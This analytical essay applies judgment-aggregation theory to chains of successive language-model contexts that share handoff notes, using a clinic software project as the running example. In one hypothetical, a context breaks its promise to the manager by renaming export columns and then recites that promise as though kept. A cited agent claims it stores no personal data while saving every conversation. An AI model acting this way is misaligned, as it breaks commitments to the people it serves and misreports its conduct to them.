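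Contexts with the same weights can disagree for ordinary reasons. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) treats such agents as random processes, and gives an example in which two agents answer 17 to a mathematical problem and a third answers 13. In its experiments, agents also often revised their answers after reading one another's reasoning. The contexts in a chain almost never read the same text, so their answers may differ even without this randomness.

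A chain can be inconsistent even if its contexts would agree perfectly on each separate question. Imagine a model that accepts any claim it considers more likely than not, and that gives each of four independent conditions an 80% chance of being true. It will accept each condition when asked about it alone, but reject the claim that all four are true, which has only a 41% chance. If four contexts each check one condition and a fifth judges whether all four are true, their answers will be inconsistent every time they are run. A context given all five questions might notice the problem.

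Experiments on groups of models suggest that shared training tends to make their answers agree, though not always on the truth. These groups are only a rough guide, because they hold discussions and contexts in a chain do not. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, replacing each participant with a model that started from that person's initial answer. The models reached full agreement much more often than the people did, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the two comparisons designed to match the scoring most closely. When Shao changed the puzzle so that a memorised solution no longer worked, groups of models in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers, so a chain that behaved this way would be consistent but usually wrong.

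On contested questions, the models were less uniform. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 discussions among groups of five models on topics from citizens' assemblies. The groups had about a third as much diversity as human assemblies, which fits the idea that models lean the same way. But the models' views moved further apart during discussion, while people's views moved closer together. So 90% agreement might be too low a figure when the question is whether a test passes, and too high when the question is whether a feature is worth building.

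*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes the problem closest to the chain's. In its groups of models, the final majority view usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, even when the members had started with different evidence. In cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, the group's final judgment was wrong 19.2% of the time because facts had dropped out during the discussion. Shared weights give every context similar leanings, but they don't give context 25 what context 23 found out about Monday mornings.

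### When the answers are numbers

Much of what a chain records is not a yes or a no. It estimates costs, running times and quantities, and these have to fit together too. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the discursive dilemma to such cases. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

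| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the panel's medians and averages do not. Multiplying the median estimates of output and employment gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion.

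A chain that gave each question to one context could do far worse. If it took output per worker from expert 1, the number of workers from expert 2 and GDP from expert 3, its first two figures would imply a GDP of 4,524 billion, but it would record 2,756 billion. The median and the average at least moderate extreme estimates.

Small mismatches between numerical estimates are almost inevitable, but they matter in practice when they affect a decision. Suppose context 10 estimates that the clinic has 400 appointments a week, context 17 estimates that each takes 15 minutes, and context 26 tells the manager that she needs 120 hours of doctors' time a week. If the clinic actually has 430 appointments of 16 minutes, which take about 115 hours, every estimate is within 10% of the true figure. But the first two estimates imply 100 hours. If 110 hours are available, the clinic has enough doctors according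 to the first two estimates but too few according to the third.

Dietrich and List prove another impossibility theorem for cases like this, in which three or more questions constrain one another. No rule for combining estimates can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent estimates from the members and always return consistent ones
- treat the members equally, and stay neutral when they split between two sets of estimates
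- settle each quantity by looking only at the estimates of that quantity
- keep its verdict when one more member comes round to it.

They think the last two demands are the easiest to question. Their main reason for keeping them is that members could otherwise shift the result by misreporting what they think, as someone can raise an average by exaggerating. This matters less for a chain whose contexts report honestly, so it loses little by letting one figure depend on the others, for example by calculating the hours from the two recorded estimates.

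Collecting more estimates is a less dependable remedy. If members guess independently, and each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high and a better than even chance of not guessing too low, the median approaches the true value of every quantity as the group grows. The contradictions then disappear, because the true values are consistent. But Dietrich and List point out that real members share evidence and other influences, and that a common influence can mislead them all, which usually limits the group's reliability however large it grows. Shared weights are such an influence. If the model tends to underestimate how long appointments take, a hundred contexts will mostly make the same mistake, and their median will still imply fewer hours than the clinic's doctors work.

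## Can handoff notes keep the chain consistent?

A group can contradict itself when its members answer each question without checking what the group has already decided. Pettit's remedy is *system-level feedback*, which is members' access to the group's existing commitments. A chain seems to have this feedback already, in its handoff notes and the rest of its record. Whether that is enough depends on whether a context can see the relevant note when it decides, and on what it does when the note conflicts with its own judgment.

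### Why groups need feedback

Contradictory majorities are not always a problem. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Two want the diving, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. There is nothing wrong with the viewers disagreeing in this way. But if they bought the station together, they would have to resolve the conflict to fill its schedule.

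The clinic's chain is in the same position as the owners because it has work to do. It can't both move the booking system to the new hosting company and leave it where it is.

Pettit's argument for feedback, in *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), depends on a distinction between being rational and reasoning. As Townsend explains it, a simple agent is rational because of its design. If the table-top robot's beliefs about a cylinder conflict, the robot can do nothing about it. A person can notice that two of her beliefs conflict, ask which is wrong and change it. Pettit calls this deliberate effort reasoning.

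Some voting rules guarantee consistent group judgments by giving some members or questions priority over others, but Pettit thinks these rules are too rigid to let the group follow the evidence. So he concludes that a group facing connected questions should look for its own inconsistencies and deal with them, which its members can't do without feedback.

A record can be used for feedback, but a log of everything that happened doesn't state what the chain holds. In the clinic's log, the decision about universal time is event 40 of 900, and most of the other events are commands and their results. Some of what the chain holds, such as its contexts' shared assumption about consent forms, isn't in the log. Somebody has to pick out the commitments, and a context then has to read the ones relevant to its next decision.

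### A rule that always favours earlier decisions

The simplest way to use a list of commitments is to let it win every argument. Under the *sequential priority rule*, a group takes questions one at a time, and its earlier judgments settle any later question on which they have implications. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, gives an exact version, which he calls priority to the past. The agent, which can be a person or a group, has an initial disposition on each proposition, meaning the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. It then works through the propositions in some order:

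- If the propositions it has accepted so far imply the new one, it accepts the new one.
- If they imply the negation of the new one, it accepts the negation.
- If they imply neither, it follows its initial disposition.

An agent that follows this rule never contradicts itself, but its conclusions can depend on the order of the questions. List calls this *path-dependence*. The clinic's three conditions for moving to the hosting company are that patient data stays in the country (p), the company can handle Monday mornings (q) and the company fits the budget (r). Suppose that contexts considering each question alone would accept each of p, q and r but reject "p and q and r".

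| | Conditions first | Conclusion first |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | accept p | reject "p and q and r" |
| Step 2 | accept q | accept p |
| Step 3 | accept r | accept q |
| Step 4 | accept "p and q and r", because it follows | reject r, because its negation follows |
| Result | move | stay |

The hosting company and every context's opinion of it are the same in both columns. Yet in the right-hand column, the chain records that the company doesn't fit the budget, which no context that looked at the budget would have concluded. If the question about patient data had come last instead, the chain would have recorded that the company sends data abroad.

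List proves that two orders can lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition if, and only if, the agent's initial dispositions conflict over it: some of the propositions the agent is disposed to accept imply that it is true, and others imply that it is false. A person can avoid path-dependence by having consistent dispositions, but a chain's dispositions may be inconsistent even if its model's views never change from one run to the next.

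Path-dependence can also produce a decision that everyone opposes. In List's version of an example from Pettit, all three members of a government are against raising taxes, but different majorities favour more spending on education, health care and defence. The members agree that they can afford any two of these increases without raising taxes, but not all three. If they vote on taxes in January, they rule out a rise and must later refuse the defence budget. If they leave taxes until April, they have already approved all three increases, and the rule commits them to raising taxes.

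Whoever sets the order of business can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's mind. In a chain this could happen by accident, when a context tidies the task list and so settles the order. The clinic could adopt a principle, such as always checking conditions before conclusions. But O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, points out that a group needs an argument to choose such a principle, and must take the premises of that argument in some order too. He suggests that groups may just have to start somewhere, as people do. An engineer can end the regress for a chain by writing the principle into the harness, but the outcome will still depend on which principle she chose.

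Pettit's main complaint about the sequential priority rule would remain even if everyone agreed on the order. When I realise that several of my beliefs imply something further, it is sometimes sensible to give up one of those beliefs, but the rule never allows this. In a footnote, Pettit notes that the rule could make a group deny that e = mc². For example, if a scientific society had already voted that a certain measurement was accurate, and that it could be accurate only if e did not equal mc², the society would later have to reject the equation, whatever the evidence for it. A good physicist would go back and check the measurement.

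A chain that had to obey its notes would have the same problem. Context 12 would have had to trust the note that listed time conversion as working and conclude that the patient whose appointment had moved was mistaken.

The rule does suit some commitments. List mentions legal systems that require courts to follow precedent, and agents for which reversing a decision would damage their credibility or be too burdensome. Breaking the promise to the clinic's manager would damage the chain's credibility. The rule about universal time would be burdensome to reverse, since somebody would have to convert every appointment in the database. But "The hosting company can handle Monday mornings" is a finding, and a better test that contradicts it should overturn it.

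List also mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the newest judgment overrides older ones that conflict with it. That would be worse for the clinic's promise, which would lapse as soon as one context judged a warning unnecessary. Both rules settle conflicts by the dates of the entries, which are usually a poor guide to which entry is wrong.

### Checking a decision before recording it

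Pettit's alternative is the *straw-vote procedure*, in which a group votes and then compares the result with its earlier judgments before treating it as final. Szigeti (2014) quotes Pettit's ten steps in full in *Why Change the Subject?*, then criticises what Pettit concludes from them. The table groups the steps and restates them for a context that reads handoff notes.

| Stage | A committee | A context in a chain |
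|---|---|---|
| Judge | Takes a majority vote on the new question | Works out its own answer |
| Check | Compares the result with the judgments on record | Looks up the earlier decisions that bear on the question and considers them together with its answer |
| Identify | Lists the judgments that can't all stand, including the new one | Does the same, and finds out what each one rests on |
| Revise | Votes on which judgment to reconsider, then votes again on that judgment | Reconsiders the judgment with the weakest support, then records the result and the reason |
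| Repeat | Returns to the list if the second vote changes nothing | Tries another judgment if that one holds up |
| Quarantine | Keeps an unresolved conflict from affecting other decisions | Marks the entries as disputed and puts off any work that depends on them |
| Give up | Admits defeat on the question, or even disbands | Stops and asks the manager |

Context 25 doubted that the hosting company could handle Monday mornings. With this procedure, it would look up the three earlier results before recording its decision not to move. It would find that the three passes and its own rejection of the move can't all be correct.

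Suppose context 25 then finds that context 23 tested the company with traffic from a Wednesday afternoon. It repeats the test with Monday's traffic, and the company fails it. Context 25 changes the entry about demand, gives the reason and records that the system should stay where it is. If context 23 had used Monday's traffic, context 25 should probably give up its doubt and recommend the move. The sequential priority rule would have made it recommend the move in both cases.

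Context 25 could not have chosen well if context 23's entry had read only "demand: pass". O'Madagain makes a similar complaint about sequential priority, which doesn't require members to state their reasons. If someone believes that a vaccine causes autism because today is Tuesday, other members should ignore that opinion, but they can't know this if they see only the vote. A human committee can ask its members what they were thinking, but context 23 has ended. A new context with the same model would form a new opinion, without any memory of the old test.

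The procedure doesn't guarantee consistency. Szigeti describes a committee that finds a contradiction, runs the straw vote and stays inconsistent because no member will change their mind. A chain is more likely to change its decisions too easily. Context 26 has no stake in what context 25 decided and may reverse it, and context 27 may reverse it again. The record should therefore include how the chain settled a conflict, so that a later context reopens it only if it has something to add.

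Pettit also allows a variant in which a single subunit reviews decisions for the whole group. In the clinic's chain, one context in five might only read all the decisions side by side and look for conflicts. This would make it easier to catch sets of three or more decisions that clash even though every pair is compatible. The other contexts could then work on the software, but they might act on conflicting decisions before the reviewer found the conflict. If context 20 renamed the export columns on a Monday, a review on Friday would come too late for the payroll program.

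A reviewer that runs on the same model would also share the other contexts' unwritten assumptions, so it might, for instance, find nothing odd about the consent forms. If it settled every conflict by its own opinion, the chain's views would be the reviewer's. It would do better to change an entry only when it can give a reason a later context could check.

### Who does the reasoning?

Pettit thinks that a group that uses the straw-vote procedure is itself a reasoning subject, because its members together control how it forms its judgments. Szigeti accepts that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, and that the group's views can be called rational or irrational, but he argues that only the members reason. When a committee discovers a contradiction, its members have reasons to think again because they care about the committee's aims. Szigeti calls these reasons group-regarding,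 but argues that they are still reasons for individuals. Reasons guide actions, and Pettit accepts that individuals do whatever a group does, so Szigeti infers that any reason for the group must also be a reason for some individual.

This objection looks even stronger against a chain than against a committee. A committee needs several people to vote, but context 25 can carry out the whole procedure alone. It finds the conflict, repeats the test and corrects the entry while no other context is running.

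The work could be spread over more contexts. Context 25 might notice the conflict and quarantine it, context 26 might repeat the test, and context 27 might correct the entry and tell the manager. No single context would have done all the reasoning. Szigeti could still reply that each context did part of it, just as three people can each write a chapter of a report.

But his explanation fits people better than contexts. A committee member has a life outside the committee, with private reasons that can conflict with her reasons as a member. Context 25 has no such life or private reasons. The record and the harness supplied the question, the earlier verdicts and the instruction to compare them. Even if context 25 does the reasoning, we need to mention the chain to explain why it reasons about this conflict at all.

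Szigeti's point matters less to the question of agency than it seems to, because List and Pettit's robot is an agent even though it doesn't reason. If the procedure reliably keeps the chain's judgments consistent and responsive to evidence, the chain meets those standards of rationality even if only its contexts reason.

Townsend, by contrast, thinks that in a straw vote the group does the reasoning and its members serve as "subpersonal machinery", roughly as parts of a brain serve a person. He sees this as a puzzle for Pettit, because if only a group agent can reason this way, the members can't have created the group agent by starting to reason this way. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as an agent also depends on whether other people recognise it as one.

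A chain avoids the puzzle because an engineer can build the check into the harness before the first context runs. But we might then credit the engineer with the chain's consistency. Szigeti argues similarly that when a university administrator imposes a sound voting procedure on a committee, the administrator, not the committee, has ensured that the committee is rational. However, the clinic's engineer provides only the procedure, and the contexts make the corrections based on what they find in the record. She need not know that a hosting company exists or that somebody tested it on a Wednesday.

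### Commitments on file and commitments in view

The straw-vote procedure works only if a context has the relevant commitments in front of it, and keeping them on file doesn't ensure this. Perrier and Bennett's *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* defines the difference precisely. The paper treats an agent's identity as a set of ingredients, such as a name, a role and a constraint, but its definitions work for any set of commitments.

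An ingredient is *active* at a step if it is present in a way that can affect what the model does next. Suppose an agent has a policy of protecting privacy. The policy is active if it is in the agent's instructions or in a document that the harness has just fetched. It is not active if it is only in the memory store. (The formal definition is looser than this example, since it lets an entry in the store count as active if the engineer has defined the ingredient that way. For a chain, the stricter reading is the useful one, because an unread note can't guide a decision.)

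Perrier and Bennett then look at a *window*, a short run of consecutive steps, and distinguish two conditions:

- *Occurrence*: for each commitment, there is a step in the window at which it is active.
- *Co-instantiation*: there is a single step in the window at which all the commitments are active.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence, because if all the commitments are active at one step, each is active at some step. But occurrence does not imply co-instantiation. For example, if a chain has two steps, and commitment p is active only at the first and commitment q only at the second, then each is active at some step, but they are never active at the same step. In logical notation, where ◇p means "p holds at some step", ◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but the converse is false.

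In the paper's three-step example, an agent's name is active at the first step, its role at the second and its safety constraint at the third. The agent can answer correctly when asked about each one separately, but it never has all three active when it chooses an action. Similarly, a cook might read on Monday that a guest is allergic to nuts and on Tuesday that the pesto contains nuts, then serve him the pesto on Wednesday because she never thought of both facts at once.

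The two conditions give two scores for a whole stretch of work:

- *Weak persistence* is the proportion of windows in which occurrence holds.
- *Strong persistence* is the proportion of windows in which co-instantiation holds.

The strong score can never exceed the weak one, but the gap between them can be as large as 1. If one commitment is active at every even-numbered step and another at every odd-numbered step, every window of two steps contains both, so the weak score is 1, but no single step contains both, so the strong score is 0.

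Context 20 needs to consider two entries when it speeds up the clinic's exports: the promise to the manager and the finding that the faster method renames two columns. Either entry alone would seem harmless. Suppose the job takes eight calls to the model, and the harness saves space by keeping only the newest search results in the model's input.

| Call | What the context does | Promise in view | Finding in view |
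|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for promises about exports | yes | no |
| 2 | Tests the faster method | no | yes |
| 3 | Opens a summary of all work on exports | yes | yes |
| 4 | Renames the columns | no | yes |
| 5 | Tells the manager what it promised her | yes | no |
| 6 | Tests the new export | no | yes |
| 7 | Corrects a spelling mistake on a web page | no | no |
| 8 | Writes up the new method | no | yes |

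We can divide the calls into four windows: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Each entry occurs at least once in each of the first three windows, so weak persistence is 3/4, or 0.75. Only window 3–4 has a call with both entries in view, so strong persistence is 1/4, or 0.25.

At call 5, the context can tell the manager exactly what it promised her, even though it broke that promise at call 4. Testing whether it could recite its commitments would not have revealed the problem. Perrier and Bennett give a similar case, in which an agent says it never stores personal data while its memory program saves every conversation to disk.

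Even the strong score is too high here. It counts window 3–4 as a success because both entries were in view at call 3, but the context renamed the columns at call 4, when the promise was no longer in view. To test whether commitments guide action, an engineer should use a one-step window and score only the steps where the chain does something the commitments bear on. In this trace, the only such step is call 4, so the score is 0.

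### Why more retrieval can make things worse

If contexts keep missing their commitments, the harness could search the record more often. Perrier and Bennett prove that this can't lower weak persistence if the search fetches every missing commitment within the window and pushes nothing relevant out of view. But real searches retrieve text that resembles the current question, so a question about investments may not bring up an agent's safety rules. At the clinic, a search for "slow exports" could easily miss a promise filed under "payroll".

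More searching can also lower strong persistence. The proof starts with an agent that has a short block of text listing all its commitments in its context at every decision. The engineers then add a search tool, and its long results push part of the block out of the context window or draw the model's attention away from it. Each commitment may still appear at some step, but they are no longer all present at every decision. Search results can also include outdated entries that contradict the current ones.

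Space is another limit. If a decision depends on k commitments and the system can never have more than k − 1 active at once, strong persistence is zero however long the system runs. Suppose the clinic's harness reserves 2,000 tokens for commitments, and each needs at least 50 tokens to be clear. The harness can then fit at most 40 commitments in a context. That is enough for most decisions, provided that the harness includes the commitments each decision depends on.

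Correcting a context in conversation has limits too. Perrier and Bennett show that if a prompt can restore only some of the ingredients an agent has lost, prompting can achieve at most that share of a full recovery. If the clinic's chain had lost five commitments and a prompt could restore only two, it could recover at most 40%. A reminder from the manager might restore the promise in context 20, but unless somebody also corrects the handoff note, context 21 will start without it.

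By the same logic, the paper predicts that commitments will turn up rarely in a bare model that depends on its prompt, more often in one with a search tool, and reliably in a system whose controller, an ordinary program, keeps track of them. It does not test these predictions on working systems. For reliable co-instantiation, it recommends blocks of text that always stay in the context, controllers that store commitments between turns, and gates that prevent an action until the required constraints are active.

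### What to write down and when to read it

A useful note has to survive two tests: a later context must be able to judge whether it still holds, and the harness or the context must be able to tell when it matters. "Manager: one week's notice" would fail both. Context 3 could have written:

> **The promise to the manager**, in force since context 3, is to give her a week's notice before any change to the format of the weekly export file, including column names. Her payroll program reads the file. Only she can waive the notice. Any context that plans to change the export code should read this note first.

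Context 20 can tell from the word "promise" that it can't drop the commitment merely because it disagrees. A test result needs a different label, along with the evidence and test conditions, so that a context with better evidence can replace it. The mention of payroll shows context 20 that renaming a column would do harm even if the data stayed the same. The instruction about the export code links the note to an action, which a harness can detect more reliably than it can identify old promises that resemble the current task.

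Reading the note at the start of a context is often not enough. Context 20 may read it in the morning and change the code fifty calls later, after compaction has reduced the morning's text to a few lines. The harness should therefore show the promise again just before the change, along with a description of what the change will do. If that description leaves out the renamed columns, the context may miss the conflict.

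Nor can every commitment stay in view all the time. The rule about universal time affects so much of the booking system that it belongs in the file every context reads. The promise about exports can stay out of view until somebody works on the export code.

Contexts also need to consult the record before they write to it. Before adding its rule about consent forms, context 9 needed to know whether the system already stored phone numbers, and it could have learned this from context 5's decision. A gate on code changes would not have helped, because context 9 changed a policy, not the program. The harness could require a context to search for related decisions before recording a new one, and the new entry could list the earlier decisions it depends on. A later context that reversed one of those earlier decisions would then know which entries to reconsider.

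## Can the chain change its mind rationally?

A chain with a consistent record may later learn that one of the entries is false. It should then change the decisions that depended on that entry and leave the others alone. Dietrich and List (2024) studied this problem in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, for groups that form their views by combining their members' views. Earlier impossibility results, such as List and Pettit's, concern whether a group's judgments are consistent at a single time. Dietrich and List asked whether those judgments can also change rationally over time.

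### Two ways to take in news

Suppose the clinic's harness runs three contexts side by side, asks them the same three questions, and records the majority answer to each:

- Is one of the doctors leaving? (p)
- Would her leaving make waiting times longer? (if p, then q)
- Will waiting times get longer? (q)

The manager then confirms that the doctor is leaving. The harness could pass the news to the three contexts, let each revise its answers, and count the votes again. Or it could leave the contexts alone and revise the majority answers it has already recorded. A way of combining judgments has *dynamic rationality*, relative to a method of revising them, if both procedures always give the same result:

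> F(J₁|p, …, Jₙ|p) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|p

J₁ to Jₙ are the judgment sets of the group's n members, and each contains the propositions that one member accepts. p is what they learn, which can be any of the propositions at issue, and J|p is the judgment set J revised after learning p. F is the *aggregation rule*, which takes the members' judgment sets and returns the group's. On the left of the equation, the members revise their judgments before the group combines them, while on the right, the group combines the judgments first and then revises.

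Majority voting fails this condition. Dietrich and List show this with a three-member example, adapted here to contexts A, B and C. At first, none of them thinks the doctor is leaving. A expects a bad flu season to lengthen waiting times anyway. B thinks the doctor's leaving would lengthen them, and C thinks it wouldn't.

| | Before: p | Before: if p, then q | Before: q | After: p | After: if p, then q | After: q |
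|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Each context revises by changing as few answers as it can while staying consistent. A and C only have to accept that the doctor is leaving. B also has to give up one of two beliefs, either that her leaving would lengthen waiting times or that they won't get longer. Dietrich and List assume that members in this position keep their view of the conditional, so B now expects longer waiting times.

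If the contexts revise their answers before the harness counts the votes, A and B outvote C, and the group expects longer waiting times. If the harness revises the recorded majority answers instead, it changes only the answer about the doctor. The recorded view is that her leaving would not affect waiting times, so the news gives the harness no reason to change its answer about them. Whether the clinic opens on Saturdays might therefore depend on when the harness counts the votes.

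The two procedures give different results because of B's view of the conditional. The majority rejected that view, which had no practical importance while everyone expected the doctor to stay. By the time the view mattered, B still held it, but the group's recorded answers no longer included it.

(The conditional here is a claim about what the doctor's leaving would bring about, so A can reject it and still accept both p and q. Logicians often read "if p, then q" more weakly, and A's answers would then be inconsistent. Dietrich and List also give an equivalent example that uses only "and" and "or".)

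### What the theorem rules out

A different voting threshold would not help. Dietrich and List first prove that the problem arises for every rule that accepts a proposition when a fixed number of members do, unless the rule demands unanimity. Their Theorem 2 extends this to a much larger class of aggregation rules, namely those that meet five conditions. Two of them, universal domain and systematicity, also appear in List and Pettit's theorem: the rule must handle every combination of rational views, and it must decide every proposition in the same way, from the members' views on that proposition alone. The other three are:

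- *Non-imposition*: the rule doesn't return the same result whatever the members think.
- *Monotonicity*: if the group accepts a proposition, it still accepts it when one more member comes to agree.
- *Non-oligarchy*: there is no fixed set of members such that the group always accepts exactly what all of them accept. This excludes dictatorship, which is an oligarchy of one.

The revision method must also meet three conditions. It must add what the members learn to their judgment sets, change nothing if they had already accepted it, and keep any complete and consistent judgment set that way, unless the new information is itself a contradiction.

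Finally, the propositions must include at least three that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. In the example, these are that the doctor is leaving, that waiting times will get longer if she leaves, and that waiting times won't get longer. By Theorem 2, when propositions are connected in this way, no rule that meets the five conditions is dynamically rational with respect to any revision method that meets the other three.

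The theorem doesn't require the group's judgments to be consistent. If we also require them to be complete and consistent, Dietrich and List show that, for practically all the standard examples, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, systematicity and dynamic rationality together.

Dietrich and List also show that each condition in Theorem 2 is necessary, since if any one is dropped, some rule satisfies the rest. Most of these rules are contrived, but majority voting is an exception that matters for AI. It is dynamically rational if more than half of the members always start with exactly the same judgment set, because the group's view is then theirs both before and after the news. Dietrich and List treat this case as rather trivial, and it would be unusual in a human committee. Three contexts that run on the same weights and read the same text might meet this condition often. But they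 would also have to revise in the same way, and models that choose their words partly at random may not.

### Settling the premises first

Dietrich and List take one escape more seriously, the *premise-based* procedure, in which the group votes only on certain basic propositions, the premises, and derives its other views from the results. This violates systematicity, because the group treats premises and conclusions differently. Anyone who learns something must likewise revise the premises first and then derive the conclusions again.

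Such procedures are dynamically rational under fairly mild conditions (Theorem 3). The group must use the same premises, and derive conclusions from them in the same way, when it votes and when it revises. When all members agree on a premise, the group must agree with them. Learning the same thing twice must have the same effect as learning it once.

We can see why this works from a single premise that members always answer yes or no. The news can't turn every yes into a no and every no into a yes, because hearing it again would turn them all back. So it either leaves all answers as they were or moves everyone to the same answer. If it changes nothing, the timing of the vote doesn't matter. If it moves everyone to yes, a later vote will be a unanimous yes, and a group that has already voted will also move to yes. The group therefore reaches the same answers on the premises, and the same conclusions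 from them, whether it votes before or after hearing the news.

In the clinic's case, both procedures would now lead the group to hold that the doctor is leaving and that her leaving won't lengthen waiting times. But these premises don't settle whether waiting times will get longer, because the flu could also lengthen them. The harness could add a premise about the flu, which A accepts and the other two reject. On both procedures, the premises would then imply that waiting times won't get longer. The group would be dynamically rational, even though A and B expect longer waiting times, for different reasons.

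Dietrich and List acknowledge another drawback of premise-based revision, which is that it may satisfy only weakened versions of the conditions on revision. A group that learns a conclusion directly may not end up accepting it. For example, the clinic's figures might show that waiting times have risen, while the group goes on deriving from its premises that they haven't. The revised judgments may also be incomplete or inconsistent if the premises don't settle every question or depend on one another. Dietrich and List leave open how serious this drawback is. Ignoring the clinic's figures would be a serious problem for software that has to work, so a harness that used this method should treat such a clash as a sign that a premise is false or missing.

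The chain has a better chance of changing its mind rationally when its members hold probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Researchers have long known that geometric averaging fits with the standard way of updating probabilities, and ordinary averaging generally doesn't. In *Consensus in Motion*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary weighted averaging also works if the members agreed on the probability of what they learn before they learned it.

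In their example, three people each give a 70% chance that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give chances of 60%, 50% and 30% both that this is true and that the country needs a new immigration policy. If they learn that the strain is real, each divides their chance that both claims are true by 0.7, and the results average about 67%. Averaging the 60%, 50% and 30% first gives about 47%, and dividing that by 0.7 also gives about 67%.

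Without the prior agreement, the results can differ widely. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that the strain is present and is sure that it would make a new policy necessary, while another thinks the chance is 20% and is sure that it wouldn't. If they then learn that the strain is present, the group's probability that a new policy is necessary is 50% if they update before averaging, but 80% if they average first.

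Even in the favourable case, the group needs a figure for the two claims together. If the record contained only the average chance of needing a new policy, about 57%, a later reader would not know how to change that number.

### Which AI systems the theorem covers

Theorem 2 applies to contexts only if something merges their judgments on several connected propositions by a rule that meets the five conditions. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares several ways for groups of models to merge their judgments into one answer, including majority, a 66% supermajority, unanimity, and a judge that reads all the answers and writes a new one. If a harness used the majority or supermajority rule separately on each of several connected questions, the theorem would apply.

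| How the system decides | Does Theorem 2 apply? |
|---|---|
| Majority or supermajority on each of several connected questions | Yes |
| One vote on one final answer | No, because the group has no connected judgments to revise |
| Unanimity on each question | No, because this is an oligarchy of all the members |
| A judge writes the final answer | No, unless the judge just counts votes question by question |
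| A different context decides each question | No, because this breaks systematicity |
| The latest context decides everything | No, because this is a dictatorship |

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which models argue with one another, reports that 20.6% of these systems rely on reaching a consensus and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments. So the theorem doesn't cover many systems that run several models at once.

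It also leaves out a chain in which only the latest context decides. If the latest is context 25, the chain's judgments are context 25's judgments. When context 25 learns something, it can revise its judgments before or after adopting them as the chain's, and the result is the same, so the chain automatically meets Dietrich and List's condition. But we can't infer anything from this about context 26, which will have context 25's note but not the rest of what context 25 knew.

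Dietrich and List discuss a similar arrangement for human groups, in which a group combines its members' judgments once, at the start, and afterwards revises only the combined result without asking the members again. They object that the group's views would no longer reflect what its members think, and that anyone who controlled the timing of the vote could influence the outcome. The first objection matters little for a chain, because the earlier contexts have ended and have no current views. But timing matters a good deal, since every handoff fixes what the next context will know, and news may arrive just before it or just after.

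### A test for handoff notes

This suggests a similar test for a chain, which is an inference from Dietrich and List's idea and not something they propose. Let H be the full history of the chain's work, and let S(H) be the handoff note that summarises it. The chain passes the test for a piece of news p if these two lead to the same decisions:

> S(H)|p and S(H|p)

In S(H)|p, one context summarises the history H, and a later context revises the summary when it learns p. In S(H|p), a context with the full history learns p, revises the decisions, and then summarises them. The two summaries can be worded differently, as long as the chain does the same thing with either.

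Suppose that in context 6, the clinic's chain needs a library (a package of ready-made code) to produce appointment letters. The context finds that library M is faster than library L and produces clearer letters, but it chooses L because M's licence doesn't allow business use. It writes "Use library L for letters" in its handoff note, and later contexts copy this line into their notes. In context 19, the manager mentions that M's publisher has lifted the restriction. Context 19 is about to rewrite the letters anyway, so changing library would take almost no extra work.

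A context with the full history would switch to M, because the only reason for rejecting it is gone. A context with only the note has an instruction to use L and news about a library that isn't in the note, so it will probably continue with L. The chain then fails the test, even though context 19 followed its note and the record contains no contradiction.

A more capable model would not solve the problem. If context 6 had instead rejected M because M garbled accented names, and had written the same note, the licence news should not change the decision. Context 19 would have the same note and the same news in both cases, so it would have no basis for switching in one and not the other. It could compare the libraries again, but the note was supposed to save it that work.

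A better note would be:

> **Use library L for letters.** M is faster and produces clearer letters, but its licence doesn't allow businesses to use it.

With this note, context 19 can see that the objection to M has gone and switch, as a context with the full history would.

| What the note contains | News arrives before the summary | News arrives after the summary | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | switch to M | stay with L | no |
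| The decision and its reasons | switch to M | switch to M | yes |

Both parts of the second sentence are necessary. If the note mentioned the licence but not M's advantages, context 19 would have a record that M was now allowed but not that it was better.

The better note works for much the same reason as a premise-based procedure. It records the premises, so a later context can change one and derive the decision again. But it passes only when the news is about a premise it contains. Suppose L's next version drops support for Arabic, and the full history includes a complaint from a patient whose name is in Arabic script. The note doesn't mention her, so context 19 might not see that the change matters.

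No short note can be adequate for every possible piece of news. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) treat a summary as a one-way message from someone who has the history to someone who must later answer a question about it. The sender writes the message before knowing the question. They prove that the shortest summary that allows good enough answers to a given range of questions is exactly as long as the shortest such message, so a wider range of possible news can require a longer note.

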